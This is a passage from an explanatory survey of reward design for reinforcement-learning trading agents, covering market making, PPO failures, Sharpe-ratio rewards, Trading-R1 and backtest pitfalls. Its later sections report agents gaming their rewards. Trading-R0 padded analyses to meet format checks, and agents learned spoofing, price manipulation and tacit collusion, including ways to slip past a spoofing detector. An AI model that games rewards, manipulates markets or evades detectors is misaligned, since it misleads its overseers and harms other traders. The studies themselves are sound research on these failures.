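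Markets Media's *J.P. Morgan to Take AI Trading Global* (2017) reported that JPMorgan planned to roll out its LOXM system worldwide after a successful European test. According to FIA, a futures industry association, Vaslav Glukhov, who headed the bank's quantitative research on electronic trading in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told a conference that the bank had used reinforcement learning to train LOXM to place limit orders. The system learned from billions of past trades, both real and simulated, Informa Connect reported alongside an interview with him. JPMorgan later phased out a separate deep-learning model for currency execution, launched in 2019, citing problems with interpreting data and with complexity (*JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos*).

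Launch announcements and conference remarks are good evidence that banks have used reinforcement learning on client orders, but weak evidence that it beats simpler methods, because the banks are selling the service. JPMorgan's remarks are about LOXM's training and launch, so they do not show that the bank still uses it.

### Rewarding a market maker

In the small order book above, a market maker might offer to buy 100 shares at 99.50 and sell 100 at 101.00. If both orders go through, it earns 150. If only the buy order goes through, it holds 100 shares and loses money if the price falls. The shares it holds are its *inventory*, which is negative if it has sold more than it has bought.

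The obvious reward is the profit at each step, made up of the earnings from the spread and the change in the value of the inventory:

$$\Psi = \text{spread earnings} + I\,\Delta m$$

Here $I$ is the inventory and $\Delta m$ is the change in the mid-price. The trouble is that the inventory term can be much larger than the spread term, and it rewards an agent for betting on price moves. Spooner and colleagues therefore reduced the reward for gains on inventory but left losses as they were:

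$$r = \Psi - \max(0,\ \eta\, I\,\Delta m)$$

The damping factor $\eta$ is the share of an inventory gain that is subtracted from the agent's reward. Suppose the agent earns \$2 from the spread while holding 100 shares, and the price moves 5 cents either way, so that the inventory gains or loses \$5. With $\eta = 0.5$, the reward is $2 + 5 - 2.5 = 4.5$ if the price rises and $2 - 5 = -3$ if it falls. The paper also tests a symmetric version, which damps gains and losses alike.

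| Reward | Price rises 5 cents | Price falls 5 cents | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain profit | 7 | −3 | 2 |
| Symmetric damping | 4.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Asymmetric damping | 4.5 | −3 | 0.75 |

Asymmetric damping lowers the average reward by 1.25, in effect a penalty for holding 100 shares. The penalty grows with the inventory and the size of the price moves, and at 160 shares it cancels the whole \$2. The agent can still bet on the price, but with moves of equal size, betting on a rise adds to the average reward only if the chance of a rise is above two-thirds, compared with one-half under plain profit. Symmetric damping leaves that threshold at one-half and makes the bet less risky, so it does little to discourage speculation.

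Spooner and colleagues tested the rewards on eight months of 2010 order data for ten European shares. The agent could choose from nine pairs of buy and sell quotes or clear its inventory with a market order. Daily profit was measured in units of 10,000 market spreads. On HSBC shares, the agent rewarded for plain profit lost 12.5 a day on average, with a standard deviation of 155. With asymmetric damping at $\eta = 0.6$, it made an average of 13.9, with a standard deviation of 10.6. With symmetric damping, it lost an average of 11.8, with a standard deviation of 214.

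The HSBC results make asymmetric damping look somewhat more effective than it was overall. It reduced the standard deviation for all ten shares but raised average profit for only five, so its main benefit was steadier results. On HSBC, as damping increased, the agents moved from large one-sided inventories to small ones near zero.

The formula is still used, for example as the baseline in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026). Other designers subtract a penalty for inventory from the reward. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a fixed amount per share held, and also values the inventory at every step instead of only at the end. The valuation is potential-based shaping, so it leaves the best policy unchanged, while the penalty is intended to change it. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement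 Learning* (2025) reports that penalties improved profitability and limited inventory risk, and that rewards based on profit alone can produce ineffective and unstable agents.

### Why doing nothing can become attractive

A market maker receives zero reward if it never trades, which is often better than the rewards it receives early in training. In Spooner and colleagues' simulator, for example, choosing actions at random lost money on HSBC shares. If an agent reacts by withdrawing from the market, it gets no evidence about which quotes might have been profitable.

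Damping and penalties can make this worse. If the agent in the worked example earned \$1 from the spread instead of \$2, holding 100 shares would still make an average profit of \$1, but the average damped reward would be −0.25. An agent that could choose not to trade would get more reward by staying out. Spooner and colleagues' agents could not do this, because they had to keep quoting on both sides unless they hit an inventory limit.

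In *JaxMARL-HFT*, Mohl, Frey and colleagues (2025) built a fast simulator around about 400 million orders for Amazon stock, covering a year of data from 2024. They trained a market maker and an execution agent in it together, each with its own PPO networks. In the version they examined most closely, the market maker's reward combined a formula based on Spooner and colleagues' with a penalty on the square of its inventory. The market maker had eight actions, including not trading, which it came to choose most often, and the inventory penalty made it choose not to trade even more often.

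None of the market makers made a net profit, and they lost about 0.2 ticks on average (a tick is the smallest price step). They still did better than the Avellaneda–Stoikov model, a standard mathematical rule for setting quotes. Mohl and colleagues point out that the reward is not scaled by the volume traded, so an agent can avoid losses by never trading. Forcing the agent to quote at every step appeared to make its results markedly worse. The researchers also suspect that their simulator contributed to the poor results, because it cancels the agent's unfilled orders at each step and the agent loses its place in the queue. If no available way of trading was profitable, an agent rewarded for profit was right to stay out. A firm that has promised to provide quotes would need to build that duty into the agent's available actions or its reward.

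The execution agent in the same simulator had to trade 600 shares and was penalised for any it left over. It quickly learned to avoid the penalty, and varying the penalty's size tenfold made little difference after the first updates. The agent's costs were up to 20% of a tick lower than those of a strategy that splits the order evenly over time.

In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making*, Nand and Guney (2026) found that a market maker was less prone to inactivity when trained with inventory penalties. They trained two agents on artificial share prices for 400 episodes of up to 200 steps, one on profit alone and the other with added penalties for holding too many shares or too little cash. They put these penalties in the formula for updating the policy and left the reward as plain profit. The agent without penalties repeatedly scored zero and stagnated for long periods, probably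 because it had set its prices so far apart that nobody would trade. The agent with penalties earned more in total and generally quoted a narrower spread.

This is a small study. Its prices follow a simple random process, the buyers' and sellers' prices are also random, and it reports its results only as graphs. Nand and Guney suggest that the penalties kept the agent from running out of cash or getting stuck with shares it could not sell. If so, the penalties made trading more profitable in their simulator, whereas in Mohl and colleagues' simulator they only lowered the agent's reward for an activity that was already unprofitable.

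Noise in the reward can also lead to inactivity. *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for intraday photovoltaic trading* (Abate, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied solar power producers in Denmark and Sweden. A producer commits to an amount of electricity the day before delivery and can trade during the day as its forecast improves. The market then settles any remaining surplus or shortfall at an *imbalance price*.

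Suppose a plant has 3 megawatt-hours more than it promised and the imbalance price is €200. Doing nothing brings in €600. Selling one megawatt-hour during the day for €210 brings in €610, so the trade adds €10. The next day the imbalance price might be €40, or the plant might fall short, and the total would change by hundreds of euros for reasons outside the agent's control. Abate and colleagues found that agents trained on the total tended to stop trading when imbalance prices were high.

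To fix this, they subtracted from the reward what the plant would have received without trading. In the example, doing nothing now gives 0 and the trade gives 10. The agent cannot affect the amount subtracted, so the best policy for average profit stays the same. Abate and colleagues report that the subtraction reduced the variance of the reward by three orders of magnitude. They also trained the agent to limit its losses on the worst days. The best policy for that goal may change, because subtracting a different amount each day can change which days count as the worst.

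They tested the method on data from 2023 and 2024 in four price zones, retraining it every six months. For a 10-megawatt plant, the agent cut annual imbalance costs by an average of €19,900, from €99,900 to €80,000, which is about a fifth of the saving possible with perfect foresight. A simple rule that traded every change in the forecast and ignored prices saved more, €29,400, though its results varied more and it did poorly when forecasts were biased. The new reward's own contribution is unclear because they tested the method without its protection against bad days, but not with the old reward.

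### A correct reward that PPO could not use

When a trading agent performs badly, its designers usually cannot tell whether the reward or the training is at fault, because nobody knows the right action. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (Wong and Campajola, 2026) studies a problem with a known solution. A broker takes orders from an informed trader, who has a signal about where the price is going, and from uninformed clients, whose orders are random. The broker then trades in the open market to manage the resulting inventory. Earlier mathematical work showed that the broker's best trading rate is a weighted sum of five quantities, including its own inventory and the current client flow, with weights that change over time.

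Wong and Campajola derived the reward from the broker's payoff in that solution. The payoff is the broker's final cash plus the value of its inventory, minus a penalty on the square of any inventory left at the end. They split the payoff into 5,000 steps and left out only a random term that averages zero, so the rewards add up, on average, to the payoff apart from a fixed starting value. Wong and Campajola checked this numerically and confirmed that dividing time into steps had almost no effect on the best action.

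They then trained PPO agents for four million steps each, which is only 800 complete episodes, and repeated every set-up with five random seeds. Without uninformed clients, an ordinary network came fairly close to the right answer. Its typical error was 5.5, on a scale of trading rates from −100 to 100. With random client orders, the results were much worse:

| Informed trader's inventory and signal | Trading rule | Average payoff | Typical error in trading rate |
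|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Known solution | 0.130 | 0 |
| Visible | PPO, ordinary network | −7.06 | 20.4 |
| Visible | PPO, network with memory | −39.19 | 31.3 |
| Hidden | Known solution with estimates of the hidden values | 0.130 | 0.7 |
| Hidden | PPO, ordinary network | −21.68 | 24.8 |
| Hidden | PPO, network with memory | −24.11 | 26.6 |

Missing information cannot explain the failure, since a rule based only on the broker's own observations did almost as well as one with full information. Wong and Campajola also tested whether the networks were too small by training networks of the same design to copy the right action in each situation. The ordinary network's typical error was 2.3 on new data and 2.1 when it controlled the trading. The network with memory copied well but was erratic when it controlled the trading. They ran this test without the random client orders, but the right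 action is still a weighted sum when those orders are present, so the ordinary network could probably represent it there too.

The most likely cause was the *critic*, the second network PPO uses to estimate how much reward will follow from each state. It could distinguish good situations from bad ones, but when Wong and Campajola compared two trading rates 20 units apart in the same situation, the critic ranked the better one higher in only 51.7% of 120 cases. A single decision out of 5,000 changes the final payoff very little, and the critic's estimates were too rough to show that difference.

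They next tried shaping, using the exact value of each state under the known solution (ignoring the limits on the trading rate) as the potential. Designers hardly ever know these values. With this potential, the average reward at each step depends only on how far the agent's action is from the right one. Even so, the average payoff rose by only 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and only three of five seeds improved. The shaped reward also varied about 75% more from step to step. The experiment did not find a reliable gain, but the interval is so wide that the true effect could be harmful or could close the whole gap to the known solution.

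An agent's bad behaviour therefore does not prove that its reward is wrong. On the same reward, the known solution scored 0.13 and PPO scored −7.06, so the reward ranked the two policies correctly and training failed to find the better one. The form of the reward can still matter. When Wong and Campajola multiplied the reward by 100, which cannot change the best policy, the payoff fell for every seed, from about −6 to −35 on average. The study covers one game and a modest amount of training, so it does not show that PPO could never solve the problem. It also does not show that rewards are usually sound, because the researchers designed this one to be correct.

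Designers who don't have a known solution can still run a weaker version of this comparison by scoring a simple strategy on the agent's reward. If the simple strategy scores higher, the agent has failed to find a policy that does better on its own reward.

When a solution is already known, it may be better to start from it than to train PPO from scratch. Wong and Campajola kept the known policy fixed, halved the cost of trading, and trained PPO to learn only a correction. All five agents improved on the unchanged policy, but they closed just 2.22% of the gap to the best policy at the new cost. When the cost rose by half instead, the agents did not reliably improve on the unchanged policy.

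## Trading for profit: returns, risk and transaction costs

An agent that trades for profit decides for itself what to buy or sell, unlike a broker following a client's instructions. The result of a single trade is weak evidence of whether the decision was good, because a sensible trade can lose money and a foolish one can make it. The agent's designers choose what it observes, how large a position it may take, what each trade costs and which measure of success determines its reward.

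### Observations, positions and costs

Saidd (2026), in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, trained an agent to trade currencies on hourly prices. The agent sees 24 hours of price indicators, ten numbers describing its account, and a list of available actions. It can hold, bet on a rise (a *long* position) or a fall (a *short* position), add to a winning or losing position, and reduce, close or reverse its position. It decides after seeing an hour's closing price and trades at the next hour's opening price, so it can't trade at a price it has already used to make its decision.

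A simpler design comes from Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, a paper from the late 1990s. Their agent's position $F$ is 1 (long), 0 (neutral) or −1 (short). Leaving out interest on cash, its return for a period is roughly

$$R_t = F_{t-1}\,r_t - \delta\,|F_t - F_{t-1}|$$

where $r_t$ is the percentage change in price and $\delta$ is the cost of trading. Reversing from long to short changes the position by 2, so it costs twice as much as selling.

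Transaction costs make the right action depend on what the agent already owns. Suppose each trade costs 0.5% and the agent expects the price to rise by 0.3% next month, with no forecast after that. An agent that already holds the asset should keep it, but one holding cash would lose 0.2% on average by buying. Moody and Saffell therefore feed the previous position back into the trading rule.

Small transaction costs add up quickly when a policy trades often. In Saidd's simulator, a policy that acted at random made 13,728 trades over about three years and lost 34.58%, while buying and holding lost 1.05%. Random trades should roughly break even before costs, so costs probably explain most of the loss.

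### Profit, log return, Sharpe ratio and drawdown

The obvious reward for a trading agent is profit after costs. An agent that maximises average profit ignores risk, so if a bet has a positive average return, its best position is the largest one the designers allow.

Another common reward is the *log return*, the logarithm of the ratio of the account's new value to its old value. Log returns from successive periods add up to the log return for the whole period. If an account gains 50% and then loses 50%, the percentages add up to zero, but the account has lost a quarter of its value. The log returns, 0.405 and −0.693, add up to −0.288, which is the logarithm of 0.75. Log returns also discourage very large bets. An agent rewarded for log return would refuse an even chance of gaining or losing half the account, while one rewarded for average profit would be indifferent to it.

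Many investors care about return relative to risk, which they usually measure with the *Sharpe ratio*. This is the average return above the return on cash, divided by the standard deviation of returns. In *An Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Algorithmic Trading* (2020), Théate and Ernst aim for a high Sharpe ratio but reward daily returns, which they describe as a relaxation of that aim. The two measures can disagree, as in this invented example, where cash earns nothing:

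| | Steady policy | Volatile policy |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly returns | 1%, 2%, 1%, 2% | 8%, −4%, 8%, −4% |
| Total return | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Average return | 1.5% | 2% |
| Standard deviation | 0.5% | 6% |
| Monthly Sharpe ratio | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| Largest fall from a peak | 0 | 4% |

An agent rewarded for profit or log return would learn the volatile policy, while one rewarded for its Sharpe ratio would learn the steady one. If the client wants the higher Sharpe ratio, profit is a hackable proxy in the sense defined earlier, because it ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

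The Sharpe ratio does not show how much to invest. Doubling the steady policy's positions doubles both its average return and its standard deviation, so the ratio stays at 3.0. Ignoring interest on the borrowed money, the total return rises to 12.5%, more than the volatile policy earns. Designers who reward the Sharpe ratio therefore have to choose the size of the positions another way.

The Sharpe ratio also counts unusually large gains as risk, a flaw that *The Recurrent Reinforcement Learning Crypto Agent* (2022) points out. If the steady policy earned 10% in its last month instead of 2%, the client would be better off, but the ratio would fall from 3.0 to 0.93.

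One remedy is to penalise only losses. A *drawdown* is a fall from the account's highest value so far. If the reward is the total return minus the largest drawdown times a weight, the steady policy scores higher than the volatile one once the weight exceeds about 0.34. If the reward instead penalises every new fall, a weight of about 0.17 is enough, because the volatile policy has two falls of 4%. If the weight is too high, the agent will do best by holding cash, much as inventory penalties could drive a market maker out of the market.

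*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) calls maximum drawdown cumbersome to optimise and instead uses a measure of downside deviation, which counts only returns on the losing side as risk.

### The differential Sharpe ratio

A Sharpe ratio describes a whole period, so it would be a sparse reward. Moody and Saffell's *differential Sharpe ratio* turns it into a reward for every step.

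The calculation keeps two moving averages, $A$ for returns and $B$ for squared returns. After each new return $R_t$, both move a small fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the new value:

$$A_t = A_{t-1} + \eta\,(R_t - A_{t-1}), \qquad B_t = B_{t-1} + \eta\,(R_t^2 - B_{t-1})$$

Since $B - A^2$ is the variance, the current Sharpe ratio is $S_t = A_t/\sqrt{B_t - A_t^2}$. For small $\eta$, the new return changes this ratio by about $\eta D_t$, where

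$$D_t = \frac{B_{t-1}(R_t - A_{t-1}) - \tfrac{1}{2}A_{t-1}(R_t^2 - B_{t-1})}{(B_{t-1} - A_{t-1}^2)^{3/2}}$$

$D_t$ is the reward. The first term in the numerator rewards a return above the recent average. The second, when that average is positive, penalises returns that are large in either direction. The undiscounted sum of the rewards, multiplied by $\eta$, is approximately the final Sharpe ratio minus the initial one. The match is inexact because the formula is an approximation and the moving averages give recent returns more weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) sets $\eta$ to about 1/252, based on the number of trading days in a year, so a return from a year ago keeps about 37% of its original weight.

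Suppose recent returns have averaged 1% with a standard deviation of 2%. The next return then earns these rewards:

| Next return | −3% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward $D_t$ | −2.75 | −0.31 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | −0.31 |

A gain of 10% earns the same reward as no gain. A less obvious problem appears after a run of losses. If the recent average is −1% instead of 1%, the second term changes sign and the formula rewards volatility. A guaranteed return of −1% then earns −0.25, while an even chance of 2% or −4%, which has the same average, earns 0.31. An agent that is losing money therefore has a reason to gamble. The reward also depends on $A$ and $B$, so an agent that cannot observe them will see the same return earn different rewards at different times.

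*Reinforcement Learning for Systematic FX Trading* (2021) reports that Moody and his colleagues got more consistent results by rewarding the differential Sharpe ratio than by rewarding profit. The differential version approximates the exact Sharpe ratio, which may make it a less effective reward. In *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), PPO agents trained on the exact ratio did significantly better than agents trained on the differential version, but this result is for the training years. The researchers expect the exact ratio to give consistently better results only if overfitting is solved.

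### Experiments that change only the reward

Saidd's reward has eleven parts. Profit after costs has a weight of 1, and forced liquidation has a penalty weight of 2. The other weights are at most 0.12, including 0.05 for drawdown and 0.10 for trading costs, which are already deducted from profit. Saidd trained seven versions of the agent, starting with profit alone (r1) and adding parts up to the full reward (r7). Each version trained for a million steps with the same form of Q-learning and the same euro–dollar prices from 2022 to the start of 2025.

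| Version | Sharpe ratio | Total return | Largest drawdown | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 (profit only) | 0.412 | 27.79% | 10.48% | 1,593 |
| r2 | 0.237 | 12.20% | 8.60% | 1,742 |
| r3 | 0.638 | 41.20% | 5.44% | 1,489 |
| r4 | 0.687 | 43.21% | 5.68% | 1,344 |
| r5 | 0.589 | 41.74% | 4.12% | 1,350 |
| r6 | 0.410 | 24.58% | 7.70% | 1,200 |
| r7 (full reward) | 0.765 | 57.09% | 2.31% | 1,157 |

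Results did not improve steadily as Saidd added parts to the reward. The second version did worse than profit alone, and the sixth lost most of the earlier gains. Every other version had a smaller drawdown than r1, which is consistent with the purpose of the penalties.

Saidd scored all of these agents in-sample, on the data they had trained on, and left the available 2025 prices unused. Each version ran with only one random seed, so the differences between versions could be partly or even mostly luck. Saidd itemises only r1 and r7, so the table doesn't show which penalty hurt the results at r2 or r6. The Sharpe ratios are also hard to compare with those from other sources. Saidd reports an annual return of 14.82% and a volatility of 4.11% for r7, which would imply a ratio of about 3.6.

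Saidd also compared a set of ten actions with a set of three. The agent returned 57.09% with a Sharpe ratio of 0.765 using ten actions, and 33.21% with a ratio of 2.433 using three. As in the invented example, the option with the higher return had the lower Sharpe ratio. These results are again in-sample.

Ratshikombo and Ghaziasgar (2026) trained agents on data from the FTSE, a family of British share indices, and changed only the reward. They then tested the agents on indices not used in training. This is a better check than Saidd's, but it is weaker than it seems because share indices often rise and fall together. Rewards based on profit led to aggressive trading and more variable results. Risk-aware and sparse rewards produced steadier policies with better control of drawdowns. The agents also differed in when they were invested. The published abstract gives the direction of these effects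 but not their size.

### Rewarding a written analysis

In *Trading-R1*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with four billion parameters to write an investment analysis and then recommend a trade. For each share and date, the model reads news, prices, company accounts, analysts' ratings and economic data. Its recommendation is one of five options, from "strong sell" to "strong buy".

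Their first attempt, Trading-R0, combined rewards for format and market outcomes in one number. The format rewards set narrow ranges for the number and length of sections and bullet points. The model learned to meet them with short, repetitive text, sometimes filling whole sections with boilerplate or padding. Some analyses had tidy headings and balanced sections but made no sense. Training was also unstable, as the model swung between satisfying the format and guessing at the market.

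Xiao and colleagues trained Trading-R1 in three stages, for structure, evidence and decisions. In each stage, the model first imitates example analyses and then trains by reinforcement learning. The algorithm is GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average. It needs no critic, the part of PPO that probably failed in Wong and Campajola's broker experiment.

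The structure reward gives full credit for five to seven sections and deducts points for more. It also checks each section for headings, bullet points, bold text and tables. Under the evidence reward, each section should have four to seven bullet points, each with an opinion of 15 to 90 words, a quotation and a source. Longer opinions and extra bullet points reduce the score.

The evidence reward also discourages padding because it averages bullet points with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. A section with four perfect bullet points scores 1. If the model adds a fifth with an opinion but no quotation or source, that bullet point scores 0.12 and the section falls to 0.58. An ordinary average would have fallen only to 0.88.

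However, the formula checks that a quotation and a source are present, not that they support the claim. In a sample analysis of Microsoft, one bullet point says that the 50-day average price has risen above the 200-day average, a pattern traders call a golden cross. The figures it cites as support are \$388.54 for the 50-day average and \$411.72 for the 200-day average, so the claim is false. The bullet point still meets the formula's requirements for length, quotation and source.

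The decision reward compares the recommendation with how the share price moved afterwards. Xiao and colleagues combine returns over the following 3, 7 and 15 days, adjust them for recent volatility, and rank the results. The top 15% count as "strong buy", the next 32% as "buy", then 38% as "hold", 12% as "sell" and 3% as "strong sell". An exact match earns 1 point, and the right direction with the wrong strength earns 0.75. Any other mistake carries a penalty of between 0.75 and 2.25 points.

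Xiao and colleagues wanted heavier penalties for false optimism, because markets fall faster than they rise. If its labels are right, their published table penalises false pessimism more. Answering "strong sell" when the correct answer is "strong buy" loses 2.25 points, and the reverse mistake loses 2. Swapping the labels would make the table fit the stated aim. With the table as labelled, a model with no skill would learn to be bullish, because always answering "buy" scores about −0.06 on average and always answering "hold" scores −0.33. With the labels swapped, the two answers score almost the same.

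Xiao and colleagues do not test the limits on padding separately, so we cannot tell how much these limits and training in stages each contributed to the improvement over Trading-R0.

### How far to trust the profits

In a test on data from June to August 2024, Trading-R1 returned 8.08% on NVIDIA shares. The paper lists the Sharpe ratio for this result as 2.72 in its results table but 1.88 in its text. Across six shares and funds, Trading-R1 had the highest Sharpe ratio on Apple and tied for the highest on NVIDIA, while other language models did better on the remaining four.

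Three months is far too short to tell which of these models performs better. If daily returns are independent, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years. For a quarter of a year that is about 2, which is larger than most of the differences between the models.

Choosing the best of many attempts makes the problem worse. If a designer tries 100 policies with no skill on one year of data, the best will on average have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5. This is *backtest overfitting*, and changing the reward, the indicators or the random seed until the results look good has the same effect. A separate test period protects against overfitting only if the designer doesn't test on that period repeatedly.

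Information from the future can also get into a test. Xiao and colleagues excluded the three test months from training and let the model see only information available on each trading day. But their data runs to May 2025, so the model could have learned from the nine months after the test which companies were doing well. The 14 shares and funds were also large and successful by 2025, which somebody choosing them in early 2024 could not have known for certain. The description of the test mentions no trading costs, and the results tables do not include the return from holding each share.

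Such gaps are common in research on trading with language models. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed this research up to September 2026. Of 80 studies that tested complete trading systems, 50 reported splitting their data chronologically, 47 reported explicit trading costs, and 48 reported controls for *survivorship bias*, the error of testing only on companies that survived. Some of the others may have taken these precautions without reporting them.

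Moody and Saffell's test is much stronger. Their agents divided money between American shares and Treasury bills from 1970 to 1994. The researchers retrained the agents each year on only the previous 20 years of data, charged 0.5% for trading, and delayed the economic data by a month because official figures come out late. Following the majority vote of 30 agents gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.63 for agents trained by Q-learning and 0.34 for holding shares throughout.

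Moody and Saffell call the improvement statistically significant, but their confidence intervals measure variation between random starting points, and all the agents traded through the same 25 years. The standard error from market luck is about 0.2 for each ratio, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Much of the gain came from a few episodes, including the falls of 1974 and 1987.

In the same study, the agents' decisions depended heavily on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates in the 1970s, more on trends in long-term rates in the 1980s, and mainly on trends in short-term rates in the early 1990s. Retraining every year lets an agent adapt to such market changes, but only after they have begun.

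All of these are tests on past data. Saidd recommends moving to paper trading (trading at live prices with pretend money) and then to small pilots with real money. The banks' systems described earlier trade live, but they carry out clients' orders, so they are not evidence that an agent can choose profitable positions.

Saidd would accept much of this criticism, as would Xiao and colleagues. Saidd presents the currency experiments as a way to study reward design and makes no claim about future profits. Xiao and colleagues recommend their model for research support and warn against using it where the stakes are high. Published work may well leave out the best results, as defenders of trading agents can argue, because a firm with a profitable agent would keep it secret. But firms also have little reason to publish their failures, and outsiders can't check the unpublished successes or failures.

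## When a profit reward leads to manipulation or collusion

A trading agent may make real profits by illegal means. A profit reward treats a dollar earned by misleading other traders the same as a dollar earned by forecasting a price, so it is a hackable proxy if designers want lawful profit. Researchers have studied two kinds of conduct that such a reward can favour, spoofing and *tacit collusion*. Spoofing is the use of misleading orders. In tacit collusion, competitors keep their profits above the competitive level without agreeing to do so.

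### Learning to spoof

The US Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Designers cannot easily write a penalty for it, because each action is legal on its own and honest traders cancel orders too. Spoofing differs from honest trading in the sequence of actions and the intent behind them.

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tested whether an agent would discover spoofing by itself. The simulated market had 1,000 ordinary traders and ten high-frequency traders who predicted price moves from the order book. The agent used Q-learning, and its reward was the gain or loss on each position it closed, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange.

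Byrd first trained a neural network to recognise spoofing in any 20 consecutive actions, using labelled examples from a hand-written spoofing program. On new examples, this detector missed one spoofing sequence and raised 36 false alarms. Byrd then compared an agent that could only buy, sell or wait with one that could also leave orders in the book and cancel them. Two more agents could take all of these actions and received some guidance from the detector.

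| Agent | Average daily profit | Average detector score (0 to 1) | Average daily loss of a high-frequency trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot leave or cancel orders | \$405 | 0.000 | \$1,776 |
| All actions, profit reward | \$61,764 | 0.755 | \$756,587 |
| All actions, reward reduced by detector | \$19,987 | 0.072 | \$86,130 |
| All actions, choices steered by detector | \$21,871 | 0.043 | \$83,964 |

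The last column leaves out the high-frequency trader closest to the exchange. The agent learned to spoof when it had the full set of actions and was rewarded only for profit. Its profit greatly understates the damage to the ten high-frequency traders, which together lost about \$7 million a day, judging by the averages. The agent collected less than 1% of that, and the rest went to the ordinary traders, whom the high-frequency traders had previously been exploiting.

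The first remedy multiplies the reward for a profitable trade by one minus the detector score $\Theta$:

$$r' = r\,(1-\Theta)$$

Unlike potential-based shaping, this remedy is meant to change the best policy. It can shrink the reward for spoofing but never make it negative. At a score of 0.755, the agent keeps about a quarter of its reward, so spoofing is still the better choice if it earns more than about four times as much as honest trading, and in this market it earned about a hundred times as much. The second remedy leaves the reward unchanged and makes the agent less likely to choose an action that would make its recent history look like spoofing.

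Byrd concludes that both remedies produced profitable agents that did not learn to spoof. The detector scores support this, but high-frequency traders still lost nearly 50 times as much to these agents as to the agent that could not spoof. The guided agents may have found legitimate uses for their extra actions, or ways to mislead other traders that the detector did not recognise. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can inhibit only what the detector recognises. Training against a detector can therefore still reward manipulation that the detector misses.

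### Why a better simulator can teach manipulation

In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) compared a simulated market in which an agent's trades move prices with a backtest, in which they do not. Mizuta used a genetic algorithm rather than reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps the most profitable candidates in each generation and randomly alters the others. Each candidate was a list of 800 decisions to buy, sell or do nothing in a market with 900 simulated traders. The search ran the market 15 million times.

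When trades could move prices, the winning candidate started a price rise by buying, then profited from the rise as trend-following traders continued it. When prices were fixed, as in a backtest, the winner bought while the price was below the asset's underlying value.

Mizuta ran the search only once and tuned the trades to a single sequence of random events, so the result shows that manipulation can emerge but not how often. It also creates a dilemma for designers, because letting simulated traders react to an agent's orders makes its training more realistic but also gives the agent a chance to learn how to deceive them.

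### Pricing algorithms that punish price cuts

Economists first studied learned collusion among sellers of ordinary goods. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two Q-learning agents set prices for competing products. Each agent saw both firms' last prices, chose its next price from 15 options, and received its own firm's profit as the reward. The agents could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

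To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues compared the average profit per firm, $\bar\pi$, with two benchmarks:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here $\pi^N$ is the profit under ordinary competition, where neither firm can gain by changing its price for one period, and $\pi^M$ is the profit if the firms act as a monopoly. $\Delta$ is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Across a wide range of learning settings, it was between 0.70 and 0.90.

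Agents may charge high prices without colluding, simply because they have not learned that a lower price would earn them more. To test for collusion, Calvano and colleagues forced one of two trained agents to cut its price for one period. The other agent responded by cutting its own price, and over the next few periods both returned to roughly their earlier prices. This punishment made the original price cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the agents had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish a price cut, most of the extra profit disappeared.

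In the most closely studied setting, $\Delta$ fell from 0.85 with two firms to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Random changes in demand reduced the two-firm value from 0.85 to between 0.70 and 0.80, and unequal costs also had a limited effect.

### Collusion between trading agents

Colluding traders in a financial market hold back their orders instead of raising a price. The following invented example uses the trading formulas from *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025). Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth \$12 more than its usual price, and each share they buy pushes the price up by 1 cent.

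| Shares bought by A and B | Price rise | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 400 (competition) | \$8.00 | \$1,600 | \$1,600 |
| 300 and 300 (cartel) | \$6.00 | \$1,800 | \$1,800 |
| 450 and 300 (A breaks ranks) | \$7.50 | \$2,025 | \$1,350 |

Both traders do better if both hold back, but each can gain for one period by buying more.

Dou and colleagues' simulated market has four kinds of participant. Informed speculators (two in the main version) know what the asset is worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random. A third group ignores news and buys more when the price is below its long-run average. A market maker sets the price, balancing the cost of holding inventory against the error in the price. Each period has a new asset, which expires when the period ends.

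The speculators are Q-learning agents rewarded for their own trading profit. They observe the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, but not each other's orders. Dou and colleagues measured collusion with Calvano and colleagues' formula, using a cartel of speculators as the upper benchmark. They found that the speculators' profits were above the competitive level in every kind of market they tested, for two different reasons.

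When there is little random trading and many investors ignore news, agents can tell from the last price whether somebody traded aggressively. They learn to hold back after a normal price and to trade aggressively after an unusually large move. The aggressive trading lowers profits for both. In one such market, $\Delta$ was about 0.75 and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. When Dou and colleagues added artificial price shocks, the agents on average ignored small ones and responded to larger ones with about the same aggression, whatever their size. When the researchers removed the last price from what the agents observed, $\Delta$ fell to zero, which is good evidence that the threat of punishment sustained the collusion.

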